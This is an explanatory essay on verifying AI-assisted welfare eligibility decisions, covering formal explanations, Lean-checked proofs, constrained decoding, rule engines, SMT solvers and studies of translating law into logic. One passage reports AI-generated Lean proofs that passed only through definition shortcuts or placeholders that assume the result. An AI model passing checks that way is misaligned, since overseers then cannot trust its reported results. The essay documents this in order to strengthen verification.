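A person can contest a stated reason even if it is not the real reason for the decision. Suppose the hidden postcode rule leads the system to refuse the 65-year-old with $1,500 a month, and the letter falsely states that her income is over the limit. She could disprove that with her bank statements and win her appeal without learning about the rule, and the county might attribute the refusal to a clerical error. Appeals can therefore correct individual decisions while the cause of the mistakes remains, unless someone compares the cases.

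### Explanations that come with a proof

A formal explanation replaces the estimate with a guarantee. It is a set of facts about the case that suffices for the outcome, whatever the other facts are. If x is the case, f(x) is the system's decision and E is a set of features, then E is sufficient when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that has the same values as x on all the features in E.

A program can find a small set of this kind by starting with every feature fixed and releasing them one at a time. After each release, it uses a solver to check whether any values of the released features could change the decision. If they could, it fixes the latest feature again. The features still fixed at the end form a set from which none can be removed without allowing the decision to change.

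For the refused 40-year-old, the method gives income as the only reason. It proves, rather than estimates, that at his income he would have been refused whatever his age or postcode. His explanation still does not reveal the unlawful rule, and no true explanation of that refusal would.

An approval reveals more. Suppose the system approves a 40-year-old in the same postcode with $1,500 a month, but would refuse a 65-year-old neighbour with the same income. Income alone does not guarantee approval, so the formal explanation has to include age. Under the lawful rule, income would have been enough, so the inclusion of age shows that the system is not following that rule. A SHAP calculation with the 30-year-old as the reference person would not show this, because the system approves every combination of the two people's features and all the scores are zero. A formal explanation starts from one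 case but covers every case that shares the listed facts, so it can reveal a rule that did not affect the person concerned.

Scores and proofs can conflict in other ways. Caraker and colleagues cite Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), who show that SHAP can rank features wrongly even in simple functions with only yes-or-no inputs.

How hard it is to compute a formal explanation, and whether it is possible at all, depends on the model. It takes very little time for a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, and solvers can also handle collections of about a hundred trees. Neural networks are much harder. In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied the method to networks with a single hidden layer of at most 20 neurons. VeriX, published by Wu, Wu and Barrett in 2023, explains small networks that recognise handwritten digits and road signs, but its guarantee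 covers only limited changes to each pixel.

Verifiers can handle much larger image classifiers, but only with proofs that cover slight changes to an image. A formal explanation must hold whatever values the released features take, and finding one requires a new proof for each feature considered for release. Releasing one word of a language model's prompt means allowing any of perhaps 100,000 tokens in its place. The method is far from being able to handle models that write whole letters.

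An office can avoid this problem when a task has explicit rules. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the language model only translates a question into program code, and running the code gives the answer. The code accurately shows how the answer followed from the translated question. It doesn't show that the model translated the question correctly, and an office can use the method only if it can write its rule as code.

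### Whether the agency can adopt a generated reason

Under the Chenery rule, a generated reason can count if it is in the letter the county sends, but not if engineers produce it later for the appeal. Even in the original letter, a table of SHAP scores would be a poor substitute for a reason, because it does not state a legal rule or connect the man's income to the limit.

The county's position is strongest if an official checks the facts, applies the limit and adopts the stated reason. That reason is then the actual reason for her decision, whatever made the model write "ineligible". Her review would also stop the refusal of the 65-year-old with $1,500, because there is no lawful reason for it. Where nobody reviews the letter, European law requires a faithful explanation, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not settle whether an estimate such as a SHAP score would meet that requirement.

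Review by an official works less well when the rule leaves room for judgement. Suppose a caseworker must decide whether to believe an applicant's report of working 14 hours a week, and the model recommends disbelief more often for people over 60. It can give a plausible reason each time, such as a missing payslip or a round number. The caseworker may sincerely adopt that reason, and it may be legally sufficient for the individual letter. No single file would show that younger applicants with the same missing payslip were believed. The county could discover this only by comparing decisions across ages, or by giving the model the same file with a different date of birth.

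## Checking each output against formal rules

Nobody can yet prove that a full-size language model will write only lawful letters, so many engineers leave the model unverified and use a small, trusted program to check its output. This approach is the main reply to the critics. In mathematics, it worked well enough in 2026 to settle famous open problems. In benefits law, it works for the parts of a decision that someone has written as exact rules, as long as the checker receives the correct facts.

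### Proposing and checking

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 work. An unreliable source can therefore propose answers as long as a reliable program decides which to accept. In the notation used earlier for guarantees about a model, the checker has to meet one condition:

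if the checker accepts reply y to prompt x, then S(x, y) is true.

This condition does not refer to the model's weights, its temperature or the random draws. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues that the randomness of language models suits them to proposing plausible proofs, and that a wrong proposal can at worst waste time and computing power. He quotes a British research funding agency making the same point: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

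Sampling affects how many attempts are needed to get a valid output. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. A model that finds a valid proof 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average, and the chance that 500 attempts all fail is about 0.7%.

The quality of the checker matters more than the quality of the model, but a leaky checker lets some of the model's errors through. Take the model that writes "eligible" 73% of the time for a household over the income limit. Suppose the checker passes every correct refusal and also one in 100 of the wrong approvals, and the county generates new letters until one passes. The share of wrong letters among those it sends is then

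0.73 × 0.01 / (0.73 × 0.01 + 0.27) = 2.6%.

With a checker that never passes a wrong approval, the share is zero, even for this very bad model.

### Mathematical proofs that a computer accepted

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a program for writing and checking such proofs as code. Its kernel checks whether a proof establishes a given statement. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of code, compared with millions for the tools and libraries that help people and models write proofs. A mistake in those tools can produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it.

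In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a statement about polynomials. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. According to the company's paper, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a system running a non-public Anthropic model had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

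Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had not yet understood the proof, but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone over it and understood it. The critics' point about sampling doesn't count against the proof that Lean accepted, even though another run of the same system might have produced a different proof, or none.

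In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson reported that the proof had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". A certificate of correctness doesn't replace a reason people can understand, so a county that could prove its refusal correct would still owe the man in San Diego a letter he could follow.

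Kernels can also have bugs, and models can help people find them. A July release note from Lean (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug.

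Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. He still recommends a second checker, because the false proof could get past both checkers only by using two different bugs. A benefits office could take the same precaution with little effort, because a program that adds two incomes and compares the total with a limit is short enough for two teams to write separately.

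More often, the kernel works correctly but the proof does not establish what people think it does. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs from one test setting because each contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list every assumption a proof uses, which exposes the placeholder, but it cannot check whether a definition means what its name suggests.

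Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with such code, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run the tests on that code.

### Whether a checked proof justifies belief

Some philosophers deny that computer checking is enough. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that a proof from a language model can never give proper mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes. They point out that reliability is not what makes something a proof. For example, the Miller-Rabin test can show that a number is almost certainly prime, with a smaller risk of error than many human proofs, but mathematicians do not count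 its result as a proof.

Their main argument comes from a puzzle about following rules. A model learns from a finite number of examples, and any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. A model may have learned a rule that matches addition in every case so far but differs in the next. People could in theory differ in this way too, but they share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that such differences between them are rare.

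Human checking does not solve the problem, in their view, because people are bad at staying alert for rare mistakes. A mathematician reading a colleague's proof knows where colleagues tend to slip, but a model can make a mistake anywhere and state it in confident prose. A caseworker who has read 200 correct letters in a row would have the same trouble staying alert for an error.

Computer checking avoids the problem of attention. Tanswell and Berg reply that if a language model translates an informal proof into formal code, the computer checks only the translation. The translated proof might be valid but not match the original, because it is trivial or rests on an extra assumption. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow do not match.

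This objection is strong when someone uses a formal proof to show that a written one is correct. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist whom Tanswell and Berg quote, has pointed out that it is much weaker when a person states the theorem formally and the model only has to prove it. The person then needs to check only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

One objection to relying on a kernel is that it means trusting a machine. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts Lean-verified claims but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). The objection may justify mathematicians continuing to read proofs, but it is a poor reason for a county to reject a checker, since courts do not expect mathematical certainty.

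The income test is also surveyable, meaning that one person can follow the whole argument and verify it. Philosophers find this quality lacking in very long computer proofs. The man in San Diego can check his own refusal in this way. The worry about translating into formal terms does apply to the benefit letter as it does in mathematics, because the law, the evidence and the letter are all in ordinary language.

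### Blocking tokens that break a format

Constrained decoding enforces a grammar or format while the model is still writing. Suppose the county wants a record with two fields, a verdict that must be "eligible" or "ineligible" and a limit that must be an amount in dollars. The program repeats these steps for each token:

1. Run the model to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary, as usual.
2. Work out from the current position in the grammar which tokens could still lead to a complete, valid record.
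3. Set the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity.
4. Renormalise, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one, and pick a token.
5. Move to the new position in the grammar.

If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the original probability of token t, the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u) if t is in A, where the sum runs over every token u in A, and 0 otherwise.

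At the start of the verdict field, for example, the model might assign a probability of 60% to "The", 30% to "ineligible" and 10% to "eligible". The grammar rules out "The", so "ineligible" rises to 75% and "eligible" to 25%.

Testing 100,000 tokens against the grammar at every step would be slow. For simple formats, Willard and Louf showed in 2023 that a program can list in advance which tokens are allowed at each position in the format, then look them up. For formats with brackets inside brackets, the program must also keep track of which brackets are still open.

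Every finished record is therefore guaranteed to fit the grammar, for every prompt and every random draw. The operator gets this guarantee about form without analysing the weights. The only exception is a record that hits the length limit before it is finished, which the program can reject.

An output can satisfy a formal grammar and still be false. A grammar that requires a dollar amount accepts $2,082, $1,354 and $2,610 alike. Restricting the field to those three figures would stop the model from inventing a limit, but it could still choose the wrong one.

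Constrained decoding can also distort the model's probabilities, because it removes invalid tokens one at a time without accounting for how much probability each path will lose later. For example, a model might be asked to complete "This application is" for a household with $1,500 a month that meets every condition. The model begins with "eligible" 10% of the time and with "in" 90% of the time. After "in", it continues with "order" 99% of the time, making "in order", and with "eligible" 1% of the time, making "ineligible".

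Without the grammar, the model writes a favourable reply, either "eligible" or "in order", in 99.1% of cases. The grammar allows only "eligible" and "ineligible". The first tokens "eligible" and "in" are both valid, so they keep their probabilities of 10% and 90%. After "in", the program blocks "order", leaving only "eligible". The constrained model therefore writes "ineligible" for the household 90% of the time, although every record is correctly formatted.

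When the model is unconstrained, "eligible" makes up 92% of its valid replies (0.10 out of 0.109). One way to get that share is to let the model write freely and discard invalid replies, which here takes about nine attempts per valid one. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park et al., 2024) proposes a less wasteful method, which uses earlier samples to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid reply and adjusts the choice of token accordingly. A county could avoid this particular problem by giving each verdict its own single-token code and explaining the codes in the prompt.

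A program given the household's income and limit could also block the wrong verdict. But it would then have made the decision itself, and the model would add nothing to the verdict.

### Letting a fixed program decide

In many designs, a rule engine (an ordinary program that contains the legal rules) makes the decision instead of the model. The model reads the documents and fills in a form, the rule engine calculates the result, and a template or the model puts that result into words.

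In the San Diego case, the model would record wages of $336 and unemployment benefit of $900, both every two weeks, with a pointer to the source document for each figure. The engine would multiply both by 2.167, the county's factor for converting two-week amounts into monthly ones, to get $728.11 and $1,950.30. It would then add them, compare the total with $2,082 and refuse assistance. The same form would give the same result on every run. The engine could also list the rules it applied, and the list would faithfully explain the calculation because those rules produced the result.

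The model can still make mistakes when it fills in the form. If it wrongly records the unemployment benefit as $900 a month, the total falls to $1,628.11 and the household passes the income test. The result would be wrong even though it is repeatable and fully documented. Constrained decoding can ensure that the frequency field contains a permitted value, but not that the value is correct. A caseworker can check this by comparing a few fields with the highlighted passages in the documents, which takes much less attention than looking for a mistake in a fluent letter.

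Engineers can also use a model to draft the rule engine. Once an agency has reviewed, tested and saved one version, every later decision runs the same program. Vandeventer and colleagues' objection about the reproducibility of model-written code therefore doesn't apply here, though it is a good objection to a system that writes new code for every applicant. A new request to the model might produce different code, as a second programmer might, but the agency has no reason to make a new request.

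Models are also reducing the expert work needed to prove things about such programs. Donaldson cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Few organisations could afford that much expert work. A model can now draft much of such a proof, and a checker can confirm it. A county could ask for a proof that, when the gross income test applies, its engine never approves a household whose recorded income exceeds the limit. The proof would cover every possible form, including combinations of incomes that had never been tested.

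People were turning law into programs long before language models existed. In 1986 researchers at Imperial College published a version of the British Nationality Act written as a logic program. Catala, a programming language developed in France, is designed for legislation that sets out calculations. Programmers put the code for each article directly beneath the article's text, so that a lawyer can check the code against the law.

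Catala also follows the way statutes are written, with a general rule first and exceptions later. A value in Catala has a default and a list of exceptions, and the program evaluates it as follows:

- If exactly one exception applies, use its value.
- If no exception applies, use the default, provided its own condition holds.
- If two exceptions apply and nobody has said which takes priority, stop with an error.

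For the food assistance rule, the default limit would be $1,354, and an exception for modified categorical eligibility would raise it to $2,082. Another exception would remove the gross income test for households with an elderly or disabled member. If a household fell under both exceptions and the code gave neither priority, the program would stop and a lawyer would have to decide which applied. An ordinary program might apply whichever exception came first without reporting the conflict.

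Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko described the language in *Catala* (2021) and used a proof assistant to verify the central steps of its compiler, the program that turns Catala code into runnable software. When they wrote the French family benefit rules in Catala, they found a bug in the official implementation. The French tax authority calculated income tax with a specialised language and compiler dating from 1990. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko reconstructed the exact meaning of that language, built a modern compiler for it and checked the results against the authority's private tests. The authority then began moving its production system to the new compiler.

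Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla connect such work to Rules as Code, a movement to have governments write a machine-executable version of a law while drafting it. OpenFisca, an open-source rule engine that began inside the French government in 2011, is one of its main tools. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales published a coded version of its community gaming regulation. PolicyEngine, a non-profit, maintains open code for American and British taxes and benefits, including federal food assistance. Georgetown University's Beeck Center has run a challenge in which teams tried to use language models to draft code for benefit rules.

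The critics' last premise largely holds for these designs, but the engine can give an official decision the properties it needs, and the critics accept that a model may translate for such a system. They still dispute how much harm a bad translation can do before someone notices.

### The income rule in a solver

A rule engine calculates a result. An SMT solver can also check a result that someone else has reached, which makes it useful for letters that a model or a caseworker has already written. For the San Diego household, let w be wages, u unemployment benefit, g gross income and L the limit, and let E stand for "the household is eligible". The solver receives

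g = w + u

if g > L, then not E

w = 728.11, u = 1,950.30, L = 2,082.

The county's letter adds the claim "not E". The solver looks for values that make all the statements true together. It finds g = 2,678.41 and E false, so it reports "satisfiable".

The check replaces the county's claim with its opposite, E. The part of the solver that handles logic finds that if E is true, the rule can hold only if g is not greater than L. The part that handles arithmetic finds that 2,678.41 is greater than 2,082. No other combination is left to try, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

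The second result is the one that proves the refusal correct. A conclusion follows from a set of premises, a relation called entailment, exactly when the premises and the opposite of the conclusion cannot all be true:

rules and facts entail "not E" ⇔ rules, facts and E are unsatisfiable together.

"Satisfiable" is a much weaker finding, because it means only that the outcome does not contradict the rules and facts. The rule above specifies only who is ineligible, so approving a household with $1,500 a month and refusing it are both consistent with the rule.

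| Given to the solver | Adding "eligible" | Adding "not eligible" | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The income rule, income of $2,678.41, limit of $2,082 | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | the household is not eligible |
| The income rule, income of $1,500, limit of $2,082 | satisfiable | satisfiable | nothing about eligibility |
| The complete list of conditions, all of them met | satisfiable | unsatisfiable | the household is eligible |
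| The income rule, with the limit recorded as both $2,082 and $2,610 | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | nothing, because the facts conflict |

The last row shows why one query is not enough. Contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so a typo in the limit would let the solver "prove" both a refusal and an approval. The county should first check that the rules and facts are satisfiable by themselves, then add the negation of the letter's outcome and check again.

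When the statements are unsatisfiable, the solver can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that contains a contradiction. In the San Diego case, the core for "eligible" contains the income rule, the addition and the three amounts. A reviewer can read it as a short reason for the refusal. If the man had also lived in another county, the residence rule alone would have contradicted "eligible", so there would have been two minimal cores and the solver might have returned either.

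Solvers do not always reach an answer. Donaldson describes proofs that stopped working after someone renamed an identifier or reordered some statements. These problems mostly arise with statements about every member of an unlimited collection, which solvers handle by educated guessing. The income rule for one household needs only addition and comparison, and a solver can always decide such problems. If a solver returns "unknown" for another rule, the county should treat the result as a failed check.

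### The CalFresh study

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built their program for checking CalFresh letters around such a solver. They first extracted a fixed vocabulary of terms, such as "gross income" and "household size", from the state's food assistance regulations and merged terms that meant nearly the same thing. OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, then translated each provision into a logical rule that used only this vocabulary. The system stored each rule with a citation to its source.

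The cases came from the state's public register of appeal decisions. For each one, the system extracted the household's circumstances, the outcome and the explanation quoted from the county's notice. The model o1 translated the explanation into logic. The solver Z3 then checked whether the regulations, the facts, the explanation and the outcome could all be true together. If they could not, Z3 returned an unsatisfiable core (a set of statements that conflict) that pointed to particular provisions.

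Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla selected 50 cases, ten for each of five eligibility conditions. They paired each case with a copy that had the same explanation but the opposite outcome, so that "terminated because gross income exceeds the limit" became a reason for granting benefits. The solver should find each original satisfiable and each copy unsatisfiable. The localisation score measures how well the unsatisfiable core identified the provision behind the original explanation.

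| Condition | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on twins | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Residency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Resources | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Student status | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Income | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The paper gives the overall accuracy as 0.977, although the five rows average 0.98. The localisation score is an F1 score, which falls when the core leaves out the right provision or adds others. A core that contains the right provision and two irrelevant ones scores 0.5, so an income score of 0.51 fits the observation that the cores consistently included the expected provision, usually with a few others. Such a core gives a reviewer a useful hint but does not establish which law the county broke.

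The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the twins are easy to catch. They contain errors that a county is unlikely to make, such as approving a household because its income is too high. A county is more likely to use last year's limit, leave out a payment or overlook an exemption, and the study did not test for those mistakes. According to the abstract, formal verification reveals violations even when an explanation seems reasonable to human readers. The experiment does not support this, because its violations came from reversing the outcomes and no human readers took part.

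The system can also miss a false explanation because of how it encodes explanations. In the San Diego case, it encoded the county's explanation as "if gross income exceeds the limit, the household is not eligible". Suppose the county sent the same letter to a household with $1,500 a month, which does not exceed the limit. The statement would be true but have no effect, so the refusal would contradict nothing, and the solver would report "satisfiable" even though the letter's stated reason was false. To catch this, the system would also have to encode the letter's claim that this household's income exceeds the limit, which contradicts the recorded $1,500.

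The study's inverted twins, which add the opposite outcome, can also test for entailment. An unsatisfiable twin can prove that the original outcome follows from the premises. A county could run both versions of every letter, but it would have to leave the letter's own reasoning out of the premises. Otherwise, an invented rule in the letter, such as "if someone is over 60, they are not eligible", could be used to prove the letter's conclusion.

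All these results also depend on o1, which nobody verified. The same model translated both the regulations and the explanations, so it could misread a term the same way twice and the solver would find no conflict. At least one rule for students, as printed in the paper, does not mention eligibility. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that translation errors can reach the solver, that they tested only cases resting on a single provision, and that logic does not fully capture rules that require judgement. They fairly describe the system as a proof of concept.

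### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a similar method, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of the safeguards in Bedrock, its service for running language models. The checks have been generally available since August 2025. A customer uploads a document, such as a set of benefit rules. A language model drafts variables and logical rules from it, which the customer can correct and test. When a chatbot later answers a question, the service translates the question and answer into logic and passes them to a solver.

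The possible results distinguish answers that are proven from answers that are only consistent with the rules and the stated facts. "Valid" means that the answer follows from the rules and facts, and "invalid" means that it contradicts them. "Satisfiable" means that the answer could be true or false, depending on unstated facts. If a chatbot told someone "You qualify, because your income of $1,500 is below the limit", the right result would be "satisfiable", since the person might fail another condition. "Impossible" means that the inputs contradict each other, like the two limits in the last row of the solver table.

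To reduce translation errors, the service produces several translations of the same text and compares them. If they differ in meaning, it reports that the text is ambiguous instead of giving a verdict. This catches occasional errors but is less likely to catch a misreading that all the translations share, such as the assumption that "income" means wages.

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". In a 2025 paper, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reported soundness above 99% on their benchmarks, meaning the system very rarely labelled an answer valid when it was not. Both figures come from the seller, and "up to" describes the best case. Soundness also does not measure how many correct answers the system fails to confirm, which matters to an office that must send every unconfirmed answer to a caseworker.

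A solver's proof is exact, so any errors must come from other steps, mainly translation. If 1% of the letters that passed such a check were wrong, a county that sent 100,000 of them would send 1,000 incorrect letters. The county could reduce that number by having the checker read incomes from confirmed form fields, which would leave much less text for a model to misread.

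## What a complete proof would have to cover

When a solver confirms that a household with $2,678.41 a month is not eligible, it proves only that this conclusion follows from a formula and some recorded numbers. To prove that the San Diego refusal letter was lawful, the county would have to establish five links:

1. from the legal text to a formal rule
2. from the evidence to the recorded facts
3. from the rule and the facts to an outcome
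4. from the outcome to the wording of the letter
5. from the program that someone verified to the program that ran

Mathematics can completely settle whether an outcome follows from a rule and a set of facts, and it can settle much about which program ran. The other links begin or end in ordinary language or in events, so the county needs other kinds of evidence for them.

### From the legal text to a formal rule

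Nobody can prove mathematically that a formula means the same as a regulation, because a proof needs both to be written in formal language. The nearest substitutes are review by a lawyer, tests on cases with known answers, and comparison of versions that people or models wrote independently.

A reviewer has to look for omissions like the one in the CalFresh study's income rule. As Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla print it, the formula leaves out the exemption for households with an elderly or disabled member. A solver using only this formula would produce a valid proof that a disabled applicant with an income of $2,100 a month is ineligible. The omission did no harm in the man's case, because nobody in his household was disabled or over 60.

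Exceptions cause trouble because an ordinary "if … then" rule always holds. To handle them, logicians developed defeasible logic, in which a more specific rule can defeat a general one. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) traces this approach to Reiter's 1980 work and reports that the problem has re-emerged in systems that infer answers statistically from legislation.

Several teams have measured how often models' translations into formal language are well formed and how often they have the right meaning, and the two rates can differ widely. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) notes that most automated approaches emphasise correct syntax, logical consistency or successful execution, and a formula can meet all three criteria and still misstate the law.

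*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies, mostly on AI agents. The translations it covers are into PDDL, which describes a planning problem by its starting situation, possible actions and goal, and into linear temporal logic, which expresses rules about order, such as "never pay before checking identity". *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests six models on writing specifications for 164 small programming tasks. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted every correct example and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one.

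Two other experiments used official rules. The Dutch government uses hand-built decision models to tell citizens whether they need a permit for work such as putting up a wind turbine. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generate its own versions of 95 of these models from the legal text. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn American tax forms and their instructions into programs, then ran the programs on returns that accountants had written.

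| Study | What the models translated | Well formed | Right in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dantas and colleagues | Planning problems, GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Dantas and colleagues | Planning problems, best fine-tuned model | – | 34.2% |
| Dantas and colleagues | Rules in temporal logic | over 90% | 44.4% to 86.11% |
| Yang and colleagues | Program specifications, six models | 7.93% to 78.05% | 1.22% to 28.05% passed every test |
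| Graus | Dutch permit rules, GPT-5.1 | – | 51% to 53% of test scenarios |
| Han and colleagues | 2025 tax forms, Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 52.5% of returns |
| Han and colleagues | 2025 tax forms, GPT-6 | – | 95% of returns |

The planning figures come from one benchmark and from models that are now old, and Dantas and colleagues rate their certainty at the lowest of four grades. The specification scores may be too low because a proof can fail due to the prover rather than the specification. When Yang and colleagues tested specifications that experts had written by hand, the best prover, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, completed all the proofs for only 30.49% of them, barely more than the 28.05% for specifications it had written itself. On these small tasks, models more often made errors in the formal language than in the meaning.

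Tax forms give the best results, but they are also the easiest material, because officials have already done much of the interpretation by turning the statute into numbered lines with instructions. Claude Fable 5.1 got 93.9% of the lines right but only 55% of the returns, since one wrong line can make a whole return wrong. Han and colleagues then had the models rewrite any line that disagreed with a set of sample returns, which brought GPT-6 to 100% on separate test returns. This does not prove the programs correct, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of their branches.

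Once two formal versions of a rule exist, a proof can compare them. Han and colleagues used an AI coding tool to compare 50 lines that Claude Opus 5.5 had programmed with a human-written reference. The tool proved 43 pairs equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the differences were the model's mistakes, and the seventh was a mistake in the human version, which used $400,000 for qualifying widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

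Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, used the same idea where no reference exists. Nine models each formalised ten provisions of EU law, and a solver searched for cases on which two versions of the same provision gave different answers. It found such a case for about half of the 304 pairs that had enough in common to compare. One difference came from a plain error, in which a model had turned a rule about the burden of proof into an extra condition.

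Another disagreement reflected a real legal dispute. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain systems that infer people's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four versions exempted any use by the police, while four others exempted it only if the data had been lawfully acquired. The European Commission and civil society groups also read the clause differently from each other. A county could use this method to find the questions that a lawyer needs to answer, but the method can miss a mistake that all the versions share, as Amazon's comparison of translations can.

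### From the evidence to the recorded facts

A digital signature could prove that a payment report came from the unemployment office and that nobody had altered it, but not that the report was accurate. The law specifies which evidence is sufficient despite this limit. California's rules treat the kind of report used in the San Diego case as "verified upon receipt", so the county could rely on it without further checks.

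The total also depended on a judgement about future income. Counties must budget with the income that a household "reasonably anticipates", which means income that the recipient and the county are reasonably certain will arrive, and must leave out any uncertain part. At the hearing in September 2020, the man testified that his unemployment benefit might end that month. If the county had found the benefit too uncertain to count when it set his budget, his income would have been $728.11, far below either limit. The record contains only the single figure of $1,950.30, and a solver would use it however uncertain the benefit was.

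### Terms that a solver cannot settle

"Reasonably anticipates" is an open-textured term, meaning nobody has fixed in advance how it applies to every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles.

"Good cause" is another such term. Under federal food assistance rules, some people who quit a job without good cause lose their benefits for a time. Illness and lack of transport can both be good cause. Suppose someone quit because a new shift meant waiting two hours for a bus. A solver can work out what follows whether or not this is good cause, but it cannot determine whether it is, because the answer is not in the regulation.

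A common reply is that an official can decide the question and the system can record the decision. The formal rule then has an input called "good cause", and the record shows who filled it in, when and why. The county can also run the solver with both values. If the household is over the income limit, the result is the same either way and nobody has to decide whether there was good cause.

This design is sensible, but it lets the county prove only that the outcome is lawful *if* the official was right about good cause. An official who wrongly enters "no" will still get a valid proof of the refusal, so the county needs appeals and comparisons between similar cases to check such judgements. Someone also has to notice which terms are open. Each model that formalised Article 5 used one reading of a disputed clause, and a programmer could easily do the same without realising there was a choice.

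### From the rule and the facts to an outcome

A full proof is already possible in this case. An SMT solver can prove that the household is ineligible under the formal rule, given its recorded income. The county still has to trust the solver, but some solvers can produce a proof certificate that a much smaller program can check.

The practical difficulty is maintaining the proofs. Donaldson reports that adding one feature to the verified operating-system kernel seL4 required about a person-year of work on its proofs. Engineers at Amazon found that proofs about an access-control program became so fragile as the code grew that they delayed releases. Benefit rules change at least once a year. A proof that holds for any income limit will still hold when the limit changes each October, but a new exemption may require a new proof.

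### From the outcome to the wording of the letter

Engineers can prove that every refusal letter produced from a template contains the right paragraph and that its figures match the record. If a language model writes the letter, a checker has to translate the text back into logic and may misread it.

An accurate letter can still leave out too much. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla quote a sentence from the San Diego notice stating that gross income exceeds "the gross income limit for a household of one", but the sentence gives no amount. In its worksheet, the county compared the man's income with the ordinary limit of $1,354, while the study's formal version used $2,082. A person with an income of $1,800 would have been over the first limit and under the second, and could not have told from that sentence which one the county had applied.

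A program can check that the letter includes the amount and the source of the limit. Officials and courts have to judge whether an ordinary reader can understand the letter well enough to contest it. An agency can inform that judgement by showing draft letters to claimants and asking what they think the letters mean.

### From the verified program to the program that ran

A proof applies to one exact version of a program. The county also needs evidence that its server ran that version and that the compiler translated it correctly into machine code. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can show that the installed program is the approved one, and hardware attestation can report which program is running. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that it translates programs correctly. According to Donaldson, that proof takes up about 32,000 of the project's 42,000 lines.

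Vosti extends proof to software that serves a language model, but it proves only that the output is repeatable. In Keystone, a British-funded project, Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London are working with EPFL, a Swiss university, to build formally verified infrastructure for serving language models. Even if they succeed, an agency will still have to trust the hardware and the people who install updates.

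### Blocking a wrong step does not finish the task

Dantas and colleagues compared whole systems for controlling AI agents against five criteria: soundness (a plan that passes is safe), completeness (the check covers the whole plan), scalability, semantic grounding (the formal rule captures the intended meaning) and utility preservation (the agent can still do its job). None met all five. Systems that check each action just before the agent takes it can handle open-ended tasks but cover only one or a few steps. Those that check a whole workflow in advance give stronger guarantees, but someone has to specify the workflow first.

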